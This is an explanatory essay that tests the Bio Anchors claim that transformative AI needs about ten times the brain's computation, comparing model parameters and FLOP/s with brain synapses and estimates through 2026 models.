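# Must AI models be ten times the size of the human brain to match human performance? The size estimates and the cost of training

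## The claim and where it comes from

Forecasts of when AI will match people often start by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. The most influential recent one is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which most readers call Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) retold the report for a general audience and gave the argument its familiar form, which is that the largest AI models were under 1% of the size of a human brain, that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a brain, and that the cost of training such a model would determine when it arrived.

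In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander called the report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, but he thought its central date, in the 2050s, was no longer plausible. The claim about size could still be right, because a forecast's date can be wrong for many reasons.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, and training adjusts them. The network makes a guess about each example, and an algorithm nudges the parameters towards values that would have made the guess better. Karnofsky gives the example of a network that works through a million labelled photographs until it can tell cats from dogs. People often liken a parameter to a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had 175 billion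 parameters.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Training costs far more than any single use, but it happens once. Afterwards, anyone with the finished model can run it as often as they like, in as many copies as their computers can hold.

The computation needed to run or train a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network handles an input. GPT-3 therefore needs about 350 billion FLOP per token, and its training compute, the total used to train it on 300 billion tokens, was 10²³ FLOP or a little more. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second. Because the quantities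 are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁶ is three orders of magnitude more than 10²³.

### The report and its summary

Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, among other causes. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she explained how the timing of transformative AI would affect its funding decisions. If transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could be more specific about which institutions and techniques to study. If it was at least 30 years off, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better. "Transformative" here meant making the world economy grow ten times faster than today, doubling every two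 and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra was building on an older way of forecasting AI. She told Filan that in the 1990s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power, extended the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI roughly when a brain's worth of computing became cheap, at $1,000 or $10,000, say. They forecast it for somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they left out the expensive part, which is searching for the program that would let such a computer run a mind. In modern AI that search is training, and she spends most of her report estimating its cost.

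Her draft is dated July 2020 and is more than 200 pages long with its appendices. She posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. There she called the numbers "very much in flux", said that they did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share the charts on social media. The numbers spread anyway, and in 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an illustrated guide to the report, saying that it had probably shaped the views of many AI safety researchers but that few people had read it all.

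Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote his summary, and he disclosed the connection. He wrote that AI models were sometimes as big as insect brains, never quite as big as mouse brains, and "not yet even 1% as big as human brains". He explained that the tenfold figure allows for the possibility that artificial networks use their size less efficiently than brains do.

These two numbers measure different things. Karnofsky's 1% compares parameters with synapses, while Cotra's factor of ten compares computation. Her central estimate was that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, against about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, so the measure does not depend on how fast the model runs. The two measures agree only if the ratio of computation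 to parameters stays constant.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in order, the argument has five premises.

1. It is possible to compare the size of an AI model with the size of a brain.
2. On that comparison, existing models are far smaller than a human brain.
3. A machine that matches people at the hardest tasks will need about ten times the brain's computation per second.
4. The cost of training a model rises steeply with its size.
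5. Such a machine will arrive when somebody can pay to train it.

Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important number in her model, because all her estimates use it directly or indirectly. She took it from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who presented his work in Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. If there is no sensible way to convert between synapses and arithmetic, "under 1%" and "ten times" are both meaningless. Cotra would also lose the unit she used to measure how far off transformative AI is, though the actual distance would not change.

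If the comparison holds but models are already as large as brains, size can no longer explain what models still do badly. The cause would have to be the design of the networks, the data they trained on, or how long they trained, and building a bigger model would be unlikely to help.

A mistake in the factor of ten matters less, because it changes the estimate of training compute without invalidating the method. In Cotra's model, a larger network also needs more training data, so training compute grows faster than model size. It would fall roughly a hundredfold if a machine needed one brain's worth of computation instead of ten, and rise by as much if it needed a hundred. Still, her estimates of total training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so the factor of ten accounts for only a small part of her uncertainty. By Epoch AI's tally, she also gave 15% of the weight to two estimates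 that don't use model size at all. One counts the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the other counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

Cotra's dates are later than Minsky's and Kurzweil's because of the cost of training. If training were cheap at any model size, Minsky and Kurzweil would have been roughly right, and human-level AI would arrive soon after brain-sized computers. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that in the extreme case, training a model ten times the size of the human brain on tasks that take days to months per attempt would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

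A date for transformative AI inferred from the cost of training could be too late or too early, and Cotra gave Filan examples of both. Several specialised models, perhaps with help from conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general model. Or there might be enough money to train the general model, but not yet the training data or the simulated environments in which it could practise.

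### What Cotra and Karnofsky did not claim

In Cotra's report, the tenfold figure is the middle of a wide probability distribution, not a threshold. Karnofsky says that a smaller model might be big enough, and that a larger one might be needed if Cotra underestimated the effective size of the brain or if brains are better designed, relative to artificial networks, than she guessed.

Cotra also tied the estimate to a date. She told Filan that ten times the brain was her median "if we had to do it in 2020", with techniques improving continuously from there. This makes the claim harder to test. If a model much smaller than ten brains does something impressive in 2026, the factor may have been too high in 2020, or techniques may have improved since, as she expected. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how fast techniques improved.

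Neither of them thought that transformative AI would actually come from one gigantic training run. In a follow-up essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that the method "acts as if" AI developers would use brute-force trial and error, and as if computing power were the only serious obstacle. He thought both assumptions were probably false. He guessed that narrow systems would prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually become less narrow, without a single master run. He valued the forecast because it put bounds on the date. If almost absurdly large training runs become affordable by some year, it would be surprising if transformative AI still didn't exist long after that. Epoch AI makes a similar point when it calls the single-big-model route a "soft upper bound" on the date.

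These hedges are sensible, and they make the forecast hard to refute because almost any single observation fits within such a wide distribution. The individual premises are easier to check, because each concerns something researchers can measure or at least estimate separately.

### Three meanings of "match human performance"

No one can test the factor of ten without first deciding what it means to "match human performance." People use the phrase in at least three senses, and Cotra's estimate applies better to some than to others.

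In the most modest sense, a model matches human performance if it does a given task, such as answering customers' calls or completing lines of code, as well as a person does. Cotra's argument doesn't require a model ten times the size of the brain for this. She thought it likely that networks trained with roughly the techniques of 2020, on tasks with quick feedback, could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour or make it much more efficient. Programmers already had TabNine, a code-completion tool built on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and she judged such tools a little useful. Karnofsky thought that GPT-3, though far smaller than a brain, wrote somewhat like a person who gives each word no more than a second's thought.

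Doing all tasks is much harder. It corresponds to artificial general intelligence, which Cotra described to Filan as a single program that matches people across the whole range of human abilities. She pictured a "virtual human" that could do whatever a remote worker does at about the same quality, speed and price. She considered this somewhat more than enough for a transformative effect, because a transformative model could be weak where people are strong and make up for it where people are weak. She lowered her size estimate slightly for this reason, so the tenfold figure is not strictly an estimate of the size needed to match people at everything.

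Matching human performance could also mean learning new tasks as fast as people do. A professional player of StarCraft or Dota, two competitive video games, trains for a few years. By Cotra's figures, the StarCraft system AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota system on 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. The Dota system matched human performance at the game itself, since it beat human players, but it did not learn the game nearly as fast as people do.

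Cotra's argument depended mostly on learning. She argued that a single model that transformed the economy would have to either replace workers across a wide range of jobs or speed up research far more than tenfold. Either way, it would keep encountering situations that its training data did not cover and need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. Her best guess was that they would have to train a model until it developed its own fast way of learning. This approach, called meta-learning, had had only limited success by 2020.

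This step is open to dispute. Karnofsky pointed out that many long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a model that can always write a good next sentence can write an essay without having trained on whole essays. Some technical reviewers of the report believed that the most important tasks, perhaps all of them, would break down this way and so cost less to train for. If they are right, a model might transform the economy while learning far more slowly than people do, and much of Cotra's case for very expensive training no longer holds. Cotra began the project leaning towards the view that slow, long-range learning would account for most of the cost, and finished it "very uncertain".

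When a small model outscores people on an exam, its score is therefore good evidence of how well it performs given tasks. The score provides little evidence of how fast the model could learn a new trade, unless the exam includes kinds of problems that the model's training never covered.

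## How a model and a brain are compared in size

The argument's first premise is that the sizes of AI models and brains can be measured on the same scale. Karnofsky compares a model's parameters with the brain's synapses. Cotra compares the FLOP a model uses per subjective second with the brain's FLOP/s. The two scales give about the same answer for GPT-3, but very different answers for a model that leaves most of its parameters unused at each step. Cotra's scale also depends on a conversion from nerve cells to arithmetic that nobody can yet check directly.

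### Parameters against synapses

A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the sending cell releases chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving cell spikes too. Neuroscientists often describe the strength of a synapse's effect with a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Similarly, a parameter in an artificial network sets how strongly one unit's output affects another, and training changes it. The argument for comparing a model's parameter count with a brain's synapse count rests on this similarity.

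Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, roughly estimates that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. He assumes about 100 billion neurons (the count he cites is 86 billion, give or take 8 billion) with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Synapses are hard to count because anatomists can see them only with an electron microscope and the tissue starts to decay soon after death. A model's size as a percentage of the brain's therefore also has a tenfold range.

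Neurons are easier to count than synapses but would be a worse measure of size. The cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and most of its neurons seem to have relatively few synapses.

Counting parts also assumes that a synapse and a parameter hold about the same amount of information. Carlsmith collected several estimates of how many bits a synapse stores. One study put the minimum at 4.7 bits, while others found evidence for about one bit or even a quarter of a bit. Computers commonly use 16 bits to store a parameter. A model with a trillion parameters has between 0.1% and 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Measured in bits, the model is between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's size at 4.7 bits per synapse, and between 1.6% and 16% at one bit per synapse. These percentages are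 somewhat too high if training doesn't fill all 16 bits with useful information.

There are also reasons to think a synapse is worth more than one parameter. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the tiny gates that let charged particles through cell membranes, which considerably outnumber synapses. In some theories of memory, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't wipe out old. One artificial system built this way had 30 extra variables per synapse.

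### Total and active parameters

The second scale needs a figure for how much arithmetic a model does, and the usual rule is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. A language model is mostly a stack of layers, and each layer mostly multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of parameters. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the computer gets each output by multiplying every input by its own parameter and adding up the results, which takes 1,000 multiplications and about 1,000 additions. For each token, the 1,000 outputs together take about 2 million FLOP, or about 2 FLOP for each of the grid's 1 million parameters.

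The rule is approximate. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, so the rule is least accurate for very long documents.

GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models instead use a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network is split into blocks and a small component picks a few blocks for each token. The active parameters are those in the chosen blocks plus the ones that every token passes through. The rest stay in memory and add no arithmetic for that token, though the next token may use them. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, therefore does about 100 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2 trillion if all its parameters were active.

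It isn't obvious whether to compare the brain's synapses with a model's total parameters or only its active ones. The total seems the better match, because most synapses are also idle at any moment. On Carlsmith's figures, an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. Comparing active parameters with all synapses leaves out the model's idle parameters but includes the brain's idle synapses, which in this example would make the model look twenty times smaller.

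### Computation per subjective second

To get from FLOP per token to FLOP per subjective second, one multiplies by the number of tokens that correspond to a second of human experience:

FLOP per subjective second ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per subjective second

Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example for language models. A person reads easy text at three or four words a second, so a subjective second is the time the model takes to read three or four words, or roughly five tokens. A model that used 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would count as about the size of a brain, since it would do about as much computation per word as a person does.

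Reading pace is a convenient choice for a model that handles only text. But a person who is reading also takes in data from seeing the room, hearing the traffic and sitting upright. For a model that takes in video, five tokens would represent a second of sight very poorly, and the model's measured size would depend heavily on the number used instead.

At five tokens a second, GPT-3 uses about 1.75 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, or 0.2% of Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. By parameter count, it is between 0.02% and 0.2% of the brain's size. The two measures roughly agree here because a network that uses all its parameters at this pace does 10 FLOP per second per parameter, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s divided among the brain's synapses is between 1 and 10 FLOP per second per synapse. The example model with 50 billion active parameters does only half a FLOP per second per stored parameter, so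 it is a smaller fraction of the brain by compute than by parameter count.

### How much arithmetic would do a brain's job

The figure of 10¹⁵ is Carlsmith's estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, for any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists and computer scientists. He warns that his sample may have leaned towards people who favour lower numbers.

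An amount of computation that is enough to match the brain may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge and wonders whether they have enough bricks. If the old bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, one can still work out how many bricks would carry the same load, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the bridge "is". For the same reason, he avoids claiming that any number of FLOP/s is equivalent to the brain. Cotra needed a single figure for the brain's size, and she took it from an estimate of what would be enough.

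He used four methods and put most weight on the first, which he calls mechanistic. It assumes that what happens inside a cell affects behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the biology. He therefore added up the arithmetic needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other signals that matter.

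For ordinary signalling, the calculation multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes arrive. Many earlier estimates used 10 spikes a second or even 100. Carlsmith thinks those rates are too high, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003, Lennie used an energy budget to estimate that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, spike about 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 spikes a second, more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, but they may mostly pick up the busiest cells. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike a second.

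| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low figure is one FLOP per spike, which is enough if a spike simply adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure is 100, which leaves a margin above a published estimate of 40 FLOP for computing how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

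A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron spikes. The computation required depends on how detailed the neuron model is and how often it is updated. Simulating 100 billion neurons takes 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simplest units from artificial networks, updated 100 times a second. A compact model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider that much detail unnecessary. The results fall in the same range as those of the first calculation, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because he says he did not choose the low and high ends independently.

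The result depends most on the choice to count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Counting all these updates would bring the total to at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem, which seems right for the simple model, because an update without a spike just adds zero. If something important does happen at a synapse between spikes, his range is too low.

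### The other three methods

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the work of a billion calculations a second. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or something else, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more than that. In the Open Philanthropy summary of his report, Carlsmith also scales up from neural networks that researchers have trained to predict the retina's output. This gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, though he suspects that the networks use far more arithmetic than the job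 requires.

He tried the same approach with vision. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about a billion FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match people fully. He calls these guesses "very made-up". His high-end guesses give between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which he takes as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

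The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing a bit of information always takes a minimum amount of energy. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so a perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ if its multipliers worked like those on current chips. This is not a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident, on other grounds, that the true requirement is far below the limit.

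The last method compares how fast the brain and computers move information. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain looked no better at this than a V100, a graphics chip of the time that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith includes both estimates in his summary but endorses neither, and they differ by a factor of at least 100.

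Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, provided that somebody has written or trained the right software, which he warns could be very difficult. He thinks it "unlikely (<10%) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required". He presents both probabilities as degrees of personal confidence. Someone could accept both and still give substantial weight to a requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's central figure. Carlsmith also allows for a requirement well below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he found the reasons for going below his mechanistic range more persuasive than the reasons for going above it.

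### Objections to the estimate

The best evidence for a much higher number concerns dendrites, the branching extensions on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can produce their own spikes and combine inputs in ways that simple addition misses, but the simplest models treat them as wires. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, which took seven layers with 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's calculation, that network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using one for every neuron would raise the estimate for the brain to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is two million times his central figure and higher than he thinks likely. When the researchers removed the currents from one kind of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

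Carlsmith was interested but not convinced. This was one study, then unpublished, and the researchers themselves thought a smaller network might do as well. They had required the network to reproduce both the cell's voltage and the timing of each spike very precisely, and the brain may not depend on that much precision. He adds that a system can take a lot of computation to predict without being able to do what the predictor does. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's work. The researchers had proposed a test that would address this last point by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If it could learn that, he says, the case for much higher estimates would be very strong.

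He also gives a general argument that dendrites can't add much computation, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs, so dendrites could multiply the total by at most about 11.

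The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a neuron processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimate counts only the computation triggered by spikes, which are rare. He points out that if dendritic branches need updating every millisecond while spikes arrive once a second, a few hundred branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold or more. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires.

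A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but a brain keeps learning while it works, and Carlsmith also wants his estimate to cover learning new tasks. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so he looked at several candidate methods and found that most take little computation. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides are active take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that learning fits within the 1 to 100 FLOP per spike he had already allowed.

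Some experts were open to the possibility that learning in the brain takes far more computation. Carlsmith replies that being unable to rule something out doesn't make it the best guess. That is fair, though it gives no reason to expect a low number either. If he is right, comparing a model that is running but not learning with a brain that does both makes the model look smaller by perhaps only a factor of two or three.

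A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but every estimate he found gives a synapse or a cell's voltage far fewer distinguishable levels than 32 bits can represent. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is therefore less demanding than the same number of standard operations, and chips built for AI can usually do low-precision arithmetic faster.

A more basic objection is that FLOP may be the wrong thing to count, because they leave out memory and the speed at which data can move, and either can be the obstacle. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than the computers could store, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that there is enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic going, so his figure can't be used to determine which actual computer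 could match a brain.

The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate of its FLOP/s depends on how finely one describes the brain. Carlsmith shows how large the error can be by applying his method to the V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors that runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the actual figure of about 10¹⁴. If counting synapses overstates the brain's computation in the same way, the brain's tasks might take far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. There is some evidence that the brain is redundant in this way, since the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be summarised by about ten variables.

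The error can also go the other way. Rosa Cao, another of Carlsmith's experts, pointed out that the brain doesn't have to compute the chemical reactions inside its cells, because they simply happen, but simulating them can take a great deal of computation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doesn't think a shortage of computing power is the main reason. Still, until simple neuron models can reproduce the worm's behavior, no one can be sure they are detailed enough to simulate a human brain.

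Much of the disagreement arises because experts place the burden of proof differently. Some want a reason to complicate simple models that have had some success, while others want proof that any of the cell's complexity can be left out. Experiments can't yet settle this, because researchers can't record all of a neuron's inputs and outputs in a living brain and don't know what task most circuits perform. Carlsmith leans towards the first group. Someone who leans towards the second can use the same evidence to estimate the brain's size as several orders of magnitude larger, which would make every model smaller by the same factor in comparison.

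### One model on both scales

The model in the earlier example, which has 1 trillion parameters with 50 billion active, uses 100 billion FLOP per token. That is 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at five tokens a second and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 1,000 tokens a second.

| Comparison | Model | Brain | Model as share of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and synapses | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1% to 1% |
| FLOP/s at 5 tokens a second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 0.05% |
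| FLOP/s at 1,000 tokens a second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10% |

The model is between 2 and 20 times larger by the first comparison than by the second. If all its parameters were active, the second figure would be 1% and most of the difference would disappear. Anyone who says a model is some percentage of a brain's size therefore has to say which scale they mean, because for mixture-of-experts models the choice can change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

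The FLOP/s comparison also depends on uncertain estimates for the brain. The model running at reading pace uses 5% of the brain's FLOP/s under Carlsmith's low estimate of 10¹³, and 0.0005% under his high estimate of 10¹⁷.

The last row matters because many recent models write out hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Going from 5 to 1,000 tokens a second increases the model's FLOP/s from 0.05% of the brain's to 10% without changing any parameters, which raises the question of whether the model has become larger.

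By Cotra's definition, a model doesn't get bigger by writing more tokens for itself, provided that those tokens count as data it processes. A thousand tokens are then 200 subjective seconds, and the model is still 0.05% of the size of a brain, though it runs 200 times as fast as a person reads. Similarly, someone who thinks about a chess move for 200 seconds does 200 times as much computation as someone who moves after one second, but this doesn't make their brain bigger.

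Two hundred copies of the model, each generating five tokens a second, would also do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s between them. But they wouldn't do the same thing as one model reasoning quickly, because each token in a chain of reasoning depends on all the ones before it. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that chips can easily serve many requests side by side but have to generate the tokens of a single answer one after another, which it estimates they do at only 50 tokens a second. At that rate, the example model would do 0.5% of the brain's FLOP/s.

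The other answer has some merit. The tokens in a chain of reasoning don't correspond to anything a person reads or hears, so counting five of them as a second is arbitrary. One could instead compare the computation the model and the brain each use to solve the same problem. Suppose the model needs 1,000 tokens, or 10¹⁴ FLOP, for a puzzle that a person solves in one second. The brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP in that time, so 10% is a reasonable figure for that puzzle. If the person needs 200 seconds, the brain uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the figure is again 0.05%. Calculated this way, the percentage describes the model's work on a particular problem and varies from problem to problem.

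For the argument about training cost, it is better to assume a fixed pace of about five tokens a second and treat long reasoning as extra time. A longer chain of reasoning does not add to what the model has stored, and it leaves the compute needed for each token almost unchanged. However, it may let a model solve problems that would otherwise need a larger one, which would make size a poorer guide to ability than it was in 2020.

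## Whether current models are under one percent of brain size

In 2021, Karnofsky put AI models at under 1% of brain size and said GPT-3 would have to grow another 100 to 1,000 times to come within range of a human brain. Both statements hold on Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. At reading pace, GPT-3 uses 1.75 × 10¹² FLOP/s, just under 0.2% of that estimate, and would have to grow about 570 times to equal it.

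The same calculation gives a very different answer at either end of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP/s | GPT-3 as share of brain | Active parameters needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 17% | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2% | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.002% | 100 trillion |

For a brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the last column takes 1% of that figure, or 10¹³ FLOP/s, and divides it by five tokens a second to get 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, that is 1 trillion active parameters.

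GPT-3 was under 1% of brain size only if the brain does more than about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is nearly six times that threshold, but his range extends well below it. On the low estimate, GPT-3 was already about a sixth of brain size. Karnofsky's statement was a fair reading of the central estimate, though "not yet even 1%" sounds more certain than the evidence allowed.

### The models of late 2026

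Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish the models' sizes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the same figures for the model that K3.1 Pro upgrades. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active for its V4-Pro, and 284 billion with 13 billion active for the smaller V4-Flash.

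Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to the technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, as Shivam (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their main models secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion total parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion, but did not estimate how many are active. The table's active counts for these models are based on an assumed share of 3% to 5%, the range in the four largest open-weight models listed.

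| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total parameters as share of synapses | FLOP/s at 5 tokens a second as share of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.02% to 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 0.1% to 1.05% | 0.05% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.06% |
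| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.2% to 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.3% to 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (estimate) | 3.5 trillion | 105 to 175 billion (assumed) | 0.4% to 3.5% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (estimate) | 4.7 trillion | 140 to 235 billion (assumed) | 0.5% to 4.7% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Measured by computation, every model in the table is still far below 1% of brain size. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need almost ten times as many active parameters to reach 1%, and is smaller than GPT-3 on this measure.

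Measured by parameters, whether current models are under 1% of brain size depends on how many synapses the brain has. If it has 10¹⁵, a model needs 10 trillion parameters to reach 1%, and no model in the table has that many. If it has 10¹⁴, a model needs only 1 trillion, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Ergo and, barely, Mistral Large 4 have all passed 1%. Karnofsky's statement was true of GPT-3 at either synapse count, but it is true of the largest models of 2026 only at the higher one.

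The computation figures also depend on the brain doing more than the low estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that estimate, even V4-Flash is above 1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro is at about 10%. The figures depend on the assumed reading pace of five tokens per second too. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts images and video as well as text, and if a second of its input were worth 48 tokens, it would reach 1% of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain with no change to the model.

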